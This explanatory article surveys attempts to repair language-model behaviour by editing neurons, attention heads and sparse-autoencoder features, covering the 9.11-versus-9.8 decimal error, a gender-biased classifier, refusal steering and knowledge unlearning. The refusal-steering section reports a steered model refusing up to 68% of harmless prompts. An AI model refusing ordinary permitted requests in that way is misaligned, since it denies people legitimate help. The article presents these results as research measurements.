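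In GPT-2, on average 47 of the 50 most important features, ranked by the damage from ablating them, had no counterpart in another SAE training run, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. Using this ranking to look for the cause of a failure would mostly have turned up features specific to one training run.

The dominant direction also inflates reconstruction scores. SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. The variance outside that direction was only about 0.1% of the total, so missing a third of it barely lowered the score.

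Delisle and Tan address this by setting the dominant direction aside, training the SAE on the rest, and adding the direction back afterward. In affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, the unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell by about a third, to 22%. But across the whole dictionary, only 44–68% of features recurred.

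Older SAEs that penalize the size of feature activations hardly had this problem, since 95–100% of their top 50 features recurred. Several newer designs control only how many features are active. This change improved reconstruction, but it also removed the penalty that discouraged these canceling sets, which made the most important features less reliable.

For existing SAEs, it helps to leave out misleading features, which point partly along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan tested this by changing five highly ranked features to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" when a sentence's subject changed. The choice had to stay the same when some other noun changed. Leaving out the misleading features raised the success rate from 0% to 32% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 4% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

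A feature-based fix also can't change anything the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimated that replacing activations with the best SAE reconstructions of the time made a model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this damage but also restores any part of the failure that the error contains.

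### The dispute over neurons

Neurons avoid several of these problems because they are parts of the model itself. They don't depend on a second network's random seed, and they leave no reconstruction error. Ablating a neuron removes exactly the term it added to the residual stream. If a neuron writes along v but is inactive on (3, 4, 0), ablating it changes nothing, whereas removing the whole direction would subtract 3 from the first number. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

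The main objection to neurons was that most seemed uninterpretable. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Nick Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons had seemed uninterpretable mostly because of the tools and older models. In many current models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, so Cammarata counts the two signs separately, as "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

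Cammarata thinks that most apparent polysemanticity arises because neurons gradually come to detect more related things during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If Cammarata is right, a neuron's uses are related even when they look unrelated, which would make side effects easier to predict but would not prevent them. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines, so switching it off could slightly affect text on those subjects. Cammarata notes that the 90% figure depends on how one counts such weak activations.

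*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gave more detailed evidence from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block contains many smaller groups of neurons, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging for a local fix because switching off a neuron should usually matter little on tokens where it is only weakly active.

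They also traced which components drive each neuron and which ones use its output. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, though some were polysemantic. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and a judge model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A harder test used the descriptions to predict a neuron's strong activations token by token and replaced the real activations with the predictions. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The descriptions therefore capture most of what a neuron does when strongly active, but they miss about a quarter of that effect, which would make it hard to edit the neuron as precisely as code.

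Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. This doesn't show that 99% of neurons have one use, because a neuron that adds one concept at a time can still be involved in unrelated tasks. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the model names the author of the fourth Gospel and when it names the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Switching off this neuron to correct an answer about the Gospel could also affect the answer about the program.

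They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can often understand what each one contributes. But fixing a fact would probably require many small changes to neurons that the model also uses elsewhere. Even so, readable neurons can be useful. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that steering with neurons' output vectors works about as well as steering with trained methods.

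Goodfire's sparsity figure came from a single model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense (non-mixture-of-experts) models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

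These counts show how many neurons a model needs to predict text in general, but a particular failure could depend on far fewer. Part of the increase may also come from the way the neurons are counted, because larger models usually have a lower loss, which makes the 2.9% allowance smaller in absolute terms. Still, if larger models use more neurons for each token, a failure could arise in more places and more neurons could compensate for an ablation.

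The reply also reexamined Goodfire's model. Tigges and colleagues had left out a shared expert that is active on every token, and including it raised the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. This weakens the case that the neurons themselves are selective, but it matters less for a fix, because switching off a neuron cannot directly affect tokens that the router never sends to it.

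A model could also have clean neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where the model needs more compression, but not in the neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. If so, neurons would be better units to switch off than directions.

Goodfire's evidence may also depend on the texts its researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asked for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. A neuron with one clear function in ordinary text could behave differently on such inputs, and a company fixing an unwanted behavior would need the fix to work on them too.

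## Repairing wrong decimal comparisons with neurons and attention heads

In 2024, many language models made the same mistake as the faulty Python function and judged 9.11 to be larger than 9.8. Three research projects tried to correct this inside small open models, two by switching off neurons and one by copying the output of attention heads from one run to another. The error is a good test for precise repair because the right answer is always clear and researchers can generate as many test cases as they like.

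### What became of the error

Larger models made the mistake too. According to an article on BestHub, the prompt engineer Riley Goodside found that GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all said 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Most models failed unless Goodside put the two numbers before the question or changed the wording. Reasoning step by step did not always help. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct notes that the whole-number parts are equal, then concludes that .11 is greater than .8 because 11 is greater than 8, the same error as in the last line of the Python function.

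Newer models get the question right. Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a page on a software vendor's site, records one reply each from Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, all correct. One reply per model is weak evidence of reliability, but broader testing also found high accuracy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary problems of a kind that earlier models had sometimes failed. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. For 92.4% of problems, it was right on all 16 attempts, four at each of four versions of the problem. On the group of tasks that includes comparing magnitudes, this stricter figure was 98.3%.

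That success depends partly on working through a problem before answering. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its score on the same group of tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. Long decimals also remain harder than short ones. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on decimals of increasing length, and Claude stayed above 90% accuracy on much longer numbers than the other two did.

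Ni blames the original error on tokenization. A model may read 9.11 as the tokens 9, point and 11, and 9.9 as 9, point and 9, which could lead it to compare 11 with 9. Another possibility is that the model has learned from text in which 9.11 comes after 9.9, such as dates, Bible references and software versions. Both explanations could be true, since a separate token for 11 would make a decimal look more like a date.

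### Switching off neurons for Bible verses

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, investigated the second explanation in October 2024 with Monitor, a tool for inspecting and changing the neurons of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Monitor relies on written descriptions of all 458,752 of the model's MLP neurons. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) explains how Transluce produced them. For each neuron, a language model read the passages that activated the neuron most strongly and proposed 25 descriptions. A second model used each description to predict the neuron's activation on other text, and the researchers kept the description whose predictions best matched the actual activations. This cost about five cents per neuron.

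When the researchers asked the model whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, Monitor showed clusters of neurons described as responding to the September 11 attacks and to Bible verses. Verse 11 comes after verse 8, and September 11 comes after September 8, so these neurons could plausibly have pushed the model toward 9.11.

Transluce then tested the idea on 1,280 decimal comparisons. The unmodified model got 55% of them right, barely better than guessing. The researchers found the 500 neurons whose descriptions best matched the phrase "bible verses" and set their activations to zero, which raised accuracy to 76%. Zeroing random sets of neurons gave 54–57%. Zeroing a set that combined neurons for several concepts gave 79% according to the results table, or 77% according to the text.

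This is a large effect for about 0.1% of the model's neurons. Errors fell from about 576 to 307, a net reduction of 47%, but the model still got nearly a quarter of the comparisons wrong. The accuracy figures alone don't show how many correct answers the change broke. Correcting 269 answers and breaking none would give the same score as correcting 369 and breaking 100.

The starting score of 55% also depends on the questions. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) studied seven small models, including the same Llama, and report that models compared two numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy. Their prompts contained a worked example, and their numbers may have been easier to compare. With different decimals or a different prompt, Transluce could have had a much smaller failure to repair.

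The random sets rule out that removing any 500 neurons would help. They are a fairly weak control, though, because most randomly chosen neurons are probably almost inactive on a question about decimals, and zeroing an inactive neuron changes nothing. Transluce matched its control by size, as *RESCUE* (2026) did for wider reasoning errors, but this does not ensure similar activity. A stricter control would zero 500 neurons that respond just as strongly to these prompts but have unrelated descriptions.

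It is also unclear whether Bible verses had much to do with the error. The neurons might respond to any two numbers separated by punctuation, and Bible references might just be the text that activates them most. Choi and colleagues compared their automated descriptions with ones that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. Predictions from the automated descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61 with the real activations, compared with 0.55 for the human ones. But a correlation of 0.61 accounts for only a little over a third of the variation. They also warn that a behavior sometimes depends on weaker activations, which their descriptions may not cover. So the intervention could have worked because it removed a more general signal about pairs of numbers.

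Transluce cautioned that the gain might partly reflect overfitting. If researchers try several search phrases and neuron counts on the same comparisons, the best result will usually look better than it would on new comparisons. Choosing the neurons on one set of decimals and measuring accuracy on another would address this.

The evaluation covered decimal comparisons and did not measure effects on the model's other abilities. The most obvious risk is to the subjects named in the neurons' descriptions. If the 500 neurons do help the model handle Bible references, zeroing them could make it worse at finding a verse or putting verses in order. Switching the neurons off only for decimal comparisons would reduce that risk, but it would require a way to recognize every such comparison, including those in the middle of a longer task.

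Monitor makes it easy to find a correction for a single prompt. A reader commenting on *Introducing Transluce* asked the same Llama model how many r's are in "berry", and it answered zero. Monitor showed clusters of neurons for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. After the reader suppressed those neurons, the model correctly answered two. Without tests on other words, it's unclear whether this improved the model's counting or only changed one answer.

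### Copying attention from a prompt that works

In August 2025, researchers led by Gustavo Sandoval at New York University reported a complete repair of the same error in the same model. They had noticed that Llama said 9.11 was bigger than 9.8 when prompted in its chat format, but correctly chose 9.8 when the prompt was just the question followed by the word "Answer".

The researchers ran the working prompt and recorded the output of the attention block in layer 10. They then ran the failing prompt and replaced that block's output with the recorded one, which is a form of activation patching. The model gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs. Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, and copying the output of any eight even-numbered heads was enough to correct the answer. Seven even-numbered heads were too few, and odd-numbered heads did not work.

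The 1,000 runs amount to only one successful test. They all used the same prompt at temperature 0, a setting at which the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so each run was bound to repeat the first. The researchers nevertheless calculated a 95% confidence interval of 99.7–100%, which would require 1,000 independent tests.

The researchers tested the repair on five pairs of decimals. The model made the error on only two of them, and the repair corrected one. The researchers describe this as 80% success, which includes the three pairs the model already ranked correctly. They also note that the repair fails on 10.9 and 10.11, and suggest that it may work only for numbers with a single digit before the decimal point.

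The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether a single head can be enough. One appendix presents a prompt with the labels "Q" and "A" as the working format, but another reports that this format fails every time. A comparison of several models reports error rates such as 95% and 85% from ten runs each, although ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. The division between even and odd heads is itself surprising, because head numbering is arbitrary and the architecture doesn't treat even heads differently. This finding needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

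Even if the reported results are accurate, the copied attention output may contain the answer "9.8" along with, or instead of, a better way of comparing decimals. Agarwal and colleagues had this problem with sign errors, where most of the apparent repair from copying activations disappeared once the signs matched. A similar control here would copy activations from a correct run on a different pair, with the larger number in the other position. If the model then ranked the pair in its own prompt correctly, the copied activations would have to contain something more general than one answer.

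The two prompts also have different lengths and begin with different tokens. The researchers copied activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter prompt, so a position in the chat prompt could receive information from a different word. The change might therefore work partly by disrupting the model's representation of the chat format, rather than only by restoring a circuit that compares numbers.

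Sandoval's team had less success with neurons. They picked eight that were more active in the chat format and steered them toward their values in the working format, at strengths up to ten, but this never corrected the answer. There was little difference between the formats to exploit. One of the neurons, for example, had an activation of 1.80 in the failing format and 1.68 in the working one. Of the 20 most active SAE features at layer 10, 16 were the same in both formats. The team concluded that the right and wrong answers come from largely the same components, active to different degrees. Transluce's partial success is consistent with this, because Transluce changed over 60 times as many neurons.

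Copying attention is of limited use as a patch because it requires a run in which the model answers the same question correctly, and anyone who has such a run already has the answer. The experiment is more useful as a diagnosis, because it suggests that the prompt's format affects the comparison through attention around layer 10. A fix would have to work without the second run, such as a fixed adjustment to the attention heads around that layer.

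NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, a summary on the university's website, says the repair works "without affecting overall performance". The experiments do not support this claim, because the researchers did not test the repaired model on other tasks. They ran one unrelated prompt, asking who Nicholas Carlini is, but only to check that the eight neurons were inactive on it.

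### Removing fifty neurons from the last layer

*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* (Singhvi, 2025) took a third approach, in an informal project with about 15 hours of research. Singhvi asked Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small Google model, questions such as whether 9.11 > 9.8, and considered only the model's scores for "Yes" and "No". Singhvi used 500 questions for each type of number, and the two decimals in a question always had the same whole-number part.

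| Numbers compared | Accuracy when the right answer is yes | Accuracy when the right answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Decimals of different lengths | 100% | 15% |
| Decimals of the same length | 100% | 5% |
| Integers of different lengths | 99% | 71% |
| Integers of the same length | 99% | 74% |

The second row, for decimals of the same length, is the most informative. Treating the digits after the point as whole numbers still gives the right order for pairs such as 9.11 and 9.80, because 11 is less than 80. A model that made only this mistake would have ranked all these pairs correctly. Gemma did even worse on them than on decimals of different lengths, because it answered yes to almost everything. Its tokenizer also splits numbers into single digits, so it has no token for 11 to compare with 8. Gemma and Llama can both fail on 9.11 and 9.8 for different reasons, so a fix for one might not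 work for the other.

Singhvi then looked for where the answer went wrong. A logit lens restricted to "Yes" and "No" gave fairly accurate answers near layer 23, but for decimals the accuracy fell almost to chance by the last layer, layer 25. Replacing the last MLP block's output with the previous block's output improved accuracy, which suggested that the last block was a source of the error.

To choose neurons within that block, Singhvi used gradient attribution to estimate how much each one contributed to the lead of "Yes" over "No". Singhvi reversed the sign of this estimate when the right answer was "No", so a neuron that pushed toward the wrong answer always got a negative score.

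Switching off the 50 most harmful of the block's 9,216 neurons improved accuracy, with the largest gains on decimals of different lengths and integers of the same length. Switching off about ten gave a smaller but useful gain. Singhvi got similar results when choosing the neurons on one part of the data and testing them on another, which guards against the kind of overfitting Transluce warned about. Some errors remained, and when the right answer was no, the model's choice still depended partly on how many digits the decimals had.

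An advantage of removing neurons from the last layer is that no later layer can compensate for them, as later layers did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments. The change also affects only the scores for the next token, so its immediate effect is easy to predict. But it can only use what earlier layers have computed, so it cannot supply a comparison that they did not make.

The chosen neurons do not seem specific to decimals. Singhvi lists the most harmful neurons separately for each of the four types of number, and the same five come first in every list. Since nearly all of Gemma's errors were wrong "Yes" answers, these neurons may contribute to a general preference for "Yes". Subtracting a constant from the score for "Yes" would be a simple control. If that worked equally well, finding the right neurons would have contributed little to the improvement. Either change could also make the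 model more likely to answer "No" to questions unrelated to numbers.

### How the three repairs compare with the code patch

| Test | Transluce | Sandoval | Singhvi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | 500 neurons, about 0.1% of the model's total | Eight attention heads, a quarter of those in one layer | 50 neurons, about 0.5% of those in one block |
| Coverage | Errors on 1,280 comparisons fell by a net 47% | Corrected one of the two failing pairs | Partial, with errors remaining when the answer is no |
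| Side effects | Unknown outside decimal comparisons | Unknown outside decimal comparisons | Some integer comparisons improved; other tasks unknown |
| Ease of checking | Readable but approximate descriptions of the neurons | Exact record of what was copied, but no proof of what it represents | Estimate of each neuron's push, but no account of its purpose |

All three repairs involve only a small share of a model's components, but that is weak evidence that their effects are local. The Python patch is local because the changed line does only one thing in that function. The neurons and heads here could also do other things, and none of the three projects found out what.

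The Python patch and the model repairs differ more clearly in coverage. The patch provably covers every pair of positive decimals. Each repair reduced the error by weakening or replacing something that seemed to cause it. None gave the model a rule for comparing decimals, so how well they work on new pairs depends on how well the rest of the network already compares decimals.

Some evidence suggests that small models have the information they need to compare numbers correctly. Yuchi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. It answered only 55% correctly, but a linear classifier applied to the model's internal activations identified the larger number 95% of the time. The information is in the activations, but the model may not use it when it answers.

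Ordinary fine-tuning on such comparisons raised Llama's accuracy to 96%, removing 92% of its errors. Transluce's best-known intervention removed about half that share from the same model, but the tasks differ, and Yuchi and colleagues trained and tested on the same prompt template. They also tried rewarding the model during training for making the comparison easier to read from its activations. This raised average accuracy across seven models from 91.6% to 94.8%, though Llama's fell slightly.

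Models that handle decimals correctly can wrongly treat version numbers as decimals. The testing company 16x Eval asked which software version was bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro incorrectly chose 9.9, and Claude Sonnet 4 chose 9.11 but explained its answer as if the versions were decimals. The Python patch would break version sorting in the same way. Version numbers, dates and Bible references would therefore be a simple way to test all three repairs for side effects.

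## Switching off sparse-autoencoder features

Singhvi chose neurons for the decimal repair by their estimated effect on the answer, without finding out what they represented, while Transluce relied on approximate descriptions of what neurons represent. Researchers who intervene on SAE features usually aim for both kinds of evidence. They read what a feature responds to and measure what changes when they switch it off.

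### From a ranking to an intervention

A researcher first collects inputs on which the model fails and chooses a number that measures the failure, such as how much higher the model scores the wrong answer than the right one. The researcher then ranks the sparse autoencoder's features by their estimated effect on that number, reads the passages on which each top feature is most active, and decides whether the feature represents something that should influence the answer. Finally, the researcher changes the unwanted features while the model runs and tests the altered model on new cases of the failure and on unrelated tasks.

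Gradient attribution can rank the features, but it can be wrong about large changes. In the earlier example, where the output was max(0, x − 2) and x went from 5 to 0, it predicted a fall of 5 instead of 3. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate method, integrated gradients, which averages the slope at ten points between the original activation and the ablated one. In the example, the slope is 1 for the first 60% of the way from 5 to 0 and 0 for the rest, so it averages 0.6, and 0.6 × 5 gives the correct fall of 3. In their small model, the extra accuracy mattered mainly in the earliest layers.

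Instead of setting a feature's activation to zero, a researcher can clamp it to another fixed value, c. If the rest of the activation stays as it was, including the SAE's reconstruction error, the result is

h' = h + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

Setting c = 0 gives the ablation formula. In the earlier example, ablating a feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2.5 changed (3, 4, 0) to (0.5, 4, 0). Clamping it to −5 gives (−4.5, 4, 0). A negative clamp does more than remove the feature. It sets the feature to a value that a standard SAE's encoder never produces, so the later layers may receive an activation unlike any in normal use. The effect also depends on whether the researcher clamps the feature on every token or only where it was already active.

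### A classifier that relied on gender

The most favorable result comes from SHIFT, a version of this procedure that Marks and colleagues tested on short professional biographies. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. On the test data, its answers matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession only 61.9% of the time.

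The researchers ranked the features by their effect on the classifier and kept 67 to inspect. For each one, they read the passages from a general text collection that activated it most, and looked at which tokens' probabilities changed most when they ablated it. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including features that promoted words associated with women, and ablated them all. They used no labels from the test data. In an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original, one-sided data with those features still ablated.

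| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Accuracy on the worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

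The predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender about half the time, so SHIFT removed nearly all of the bias. After retraining, the SHIFT classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data. Choosing features by human judgment worked as well overall as choosing them with the help of gender labels, and better for the worst-off group.

Marks and colleagues could not run SHIFT with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. However, they used "neurons" to mean single entries of the vectors that the SAEs decomposed, not the hidden MLP units that Cammarata and others have since found easier to interpret. Their result therefore does not rule out a version of SHIFT that uses MLP neurons.

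The task suits the method unusually well. The classifier had already learned useful information about profession, so removing the competing information was enough. Ablation could not have supplied the information about profession if it had been missing. Gender is also easy to recognize in a feature's top examples, and it clearly should not determine whether someone is classified as a nurse. It would be much harder to tell from a list of features which ones should not affect the sign of the third term in a determinant.

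Most importantly, the classifier only had to tell nurses from professors. Features that promote words associated with women are useless for that task, but a chatbot needs them to write a biography of a woman. Marks and colleagues evaluated only the classifier's labels, so their evaluation would not have detected any damage to Pythia's ability to write. Testing one small program after deleting most of a shared library would similarly miss failures in other programs that use the library.

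### Side effects in general-purpose models

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) strengthened a feature in Microsoft's chatbot Phi-3 Mini, rather than removing one, to make it refuse more harmful requests. To avoid side effects, the feature would still have needed to serve a single purpose.

To find candidate features, the researchers asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the features, fewer than 100, that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped candidates to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless requests that includes many jailbreaks. Several features increased refusals, and they used the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

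| Measure | Unmodified | Clamped to 10 | Clamped to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success rate of jailbreaks over several turns | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions on many subjects) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
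| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The feature controlled refusal, and although it was found with a single prompt, it affected responses to many kinds of harmful request. But at the higher setting, refusals of harmless prompts rose by 62 percentage points, compared with 38 for harmful ones. The model also lost more than half its accuracy on school mathematics. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so over-refusal does not explain the drop. On MMLU, where guessing would score 25%, the altered model strongly favored option C.

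Strengthening a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, could lower the benchmark scores even more, and in one answer the model said that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also refused more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The damage therefore seems to come from the intervention itself more than from anything specific to refusal.

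One likely reason is that the clamp applied to every token. Where the refusal feature would normally be inactive, clamping it to 12 adds 12 units of its direction, even in the middle of an arithmetic problem. O'Brien and colleagues suggest intervening only when a separate classifier is unsure whether a prompt is safe. They also used a fairly small SAE, with 24,576 features, and a larger one might contain a narrower refusal feature.

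Weaker interventions do less general damage, but their effects can still be surprising. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, adding each feature's direction at strengths from −20 to 20. No feature greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU at strengths between −5 and 5, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

Within the safer range, the features often had the intended kind of effect. Moving a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, although it did not seem to activate on text about immigration. A feature specifically about immigration changed that share by only 3.9%.

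Feature names were also an unreliable guide. Strengthening a feature that Anthropic labeled "gender bias awareness" increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the label suggests that it would reduce bias. The label came from the passages that activate the feature, which don't necessarily show how the feature affects the output. A person carrying out SHIFT's reading step on this feature could easily have made the wrong choice.

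Two features gave better results: strengthening either "multiple perspectives and balance" or "neutrality and impartiality" tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of a standard test. Setting the first feature to 5 lowered measured age bias by 17% and the overall bias score by about 3%, without reducing accuracy on the test. This is promising, but the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions with only ten sampled answers each, which made small effects hard to detect. The researchers also steered the model while it was reading the question, so some of the effects may have come from changing how the model understood the question.

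### Behaviors that survive an ablation

Although turning a feature up can do too much, switching one off can have no effect. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove hazardous biology knowledge from two small Gemma models. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and kept only those that a model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, because a correct answer to a single ordering could have been a lucky guess. This left 172 questions for the older model.

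One feature in that model responded to text about evolution, mutation and natural selection. On a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, it was active mainly on the correct answer, A. Setting the feature to zero had no noticeable effect, and the model still gave A a probability above 0.99. Clamping it to −5 changed very little. The probability of A began to fall between −10 and −15, and by about −20 the model gave the wrong answer C a probability above 0.99.

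A clamp of −20 is a much bigger change than an ablation. At the feature's highest activation on these questions, 10.88, the clamp subtracts 30.88 units of the feature's direction, nearly three times as much as ablation does. Where the activation is 2, it subtracts 11 times as much. The outcome also does not look much like forgetting. A model without the knowledge should be unsure, but this one was confidently wrong, and it still answered correctly under 5 of the 24 orderings.

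Farrell and colleagues then clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once in the newer model, choosing ones that were often active in text about biological weapons and rarely active in ordinary text. They clamped each feature only where it was already active. This suppressed about as much knowledge as an existing fine-tuning method. It did more damage to answers about subjects such as history and geography, but increased the model's prediction error on ordinary web text by less. The knowledge stayed in the weights, so anyone who could run the model without the clamps could get it back.

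They also tested whether the choice of features mattered by clamping a randomly selected feature whenever a chosen one was active. In the newer model, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage, which would be expected if the chosen features represented biology knowledge. In the older model, random features worked just as well as the chosen ones. The SAE may have served mainly to detect biology text in that model, with any large enough change to the activations at that point disrupting the answer.

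Work on a newer model points to the same weakness in ablation. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B-IT's default assistant from the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behavior the researchers had tied to it. They give no figures, so this is weak evidence about how often ablation fails. They suggest that several features may represent the same concept, so the others remain when one is ablated. The model may also carry the same information at several tokens and recover it from another position.

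For their main analysis, Danilov and colleagues therefore pushed each feature in both directions by twice its peak activation. This revealed that the default assistant sometimes became theatrical, and even added stage directions, when a user expressed strong emotion. One feature linked to this style was active in 4.3% of ordinary assistant conversations, but in 23% of those where the user expressed stress. In the examples the researchers show, pushing this feature in the negative direction brought the assistant back toward its normal manner, but they do not report how often this worked.

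Strong pushes can produce an effect even when the direction means nothing, which is the opposite of ablation's weakness. Danilov and colleagues applied the same test to 150 random directions, and 86 changed the model's output consistently enough to pass. Most of those effects were incoherent, and none of the random directions made a character behave like the assistant, though some real features did. But a researcher who checked only whether pushing a feature changed the output would often have been misled.

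Ablating features in groups addresses the problem of shared concepts more directly. Hoang and colleagues selected features in Gemma-2-2B that were active on at least 90% of the prompts the model answered correctly in a task. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of words, and the model had to find the right label for a new list. Ablating nine features together lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Matching features by activity is a much stricter control than Transluce's random neurons.

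How much the ablation removed depended on the SAE. For the same task, an SAE of the older type that penalizes activations yielded 25 features, and ablating all of them lowered accuracy only to 76.5%. A company that relied on that SAE would have missed most of what the model was using.

Switching off a group of features can also create new side effects. For the SAE that gave the 18.4% result, Hoang and colleagues report an overlap which implies that four of the five features selected for a copying task were also among the nine selected for the labeling task. Switching off those nine to stop the model from labeling words would probably impair copying too. Using more features improves coverage, but unrelated tasks may depend on each added feature.

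### Choosing features before intervening

Some of these failures could come from choosing the wrong features. SHIFT ranked features by their estimated effect on the classifier, while Farrell and colleagues chose theirs by how often they were active in biology text. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* examines this difference in four models. Suppose two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, but only the second affects the output. The first is then perfectly correlated with the output, even though changing it alone has no effect on the output.

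Scores based on such correlations were badly misleading. For the features with the steepest lines, fitting a straight line between a feature's activity and the output typically overstated the effect of a small change in that activity by a factor of more than 100. In three of the models, the method also predicted almost no effect for about a third of the ablations where the gradient showed an effect. Nearly all of those features were active only on earlier tokens, but the fit used only the last token.

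Gradient attribution was a better way to choose features. In 28 comparisons between candidate features, it ranked the one with the largest actual steering effect first 16 times, compared with three times for a standard selection score and once for the slope of the fitted line. In every combination of model and task, ablating groups of up to ten features chosen by gradient attribution also had larger effects on new prompts than ablating groups chosen by correlation.

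This is good evidence for the ranking step in SHIFT, but it has limits. When the researchers pushed features by five times their highest normal activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features. A large effect on one answer also doesn't guarantee a good repair, because the same feature could strongly affect many other answers.

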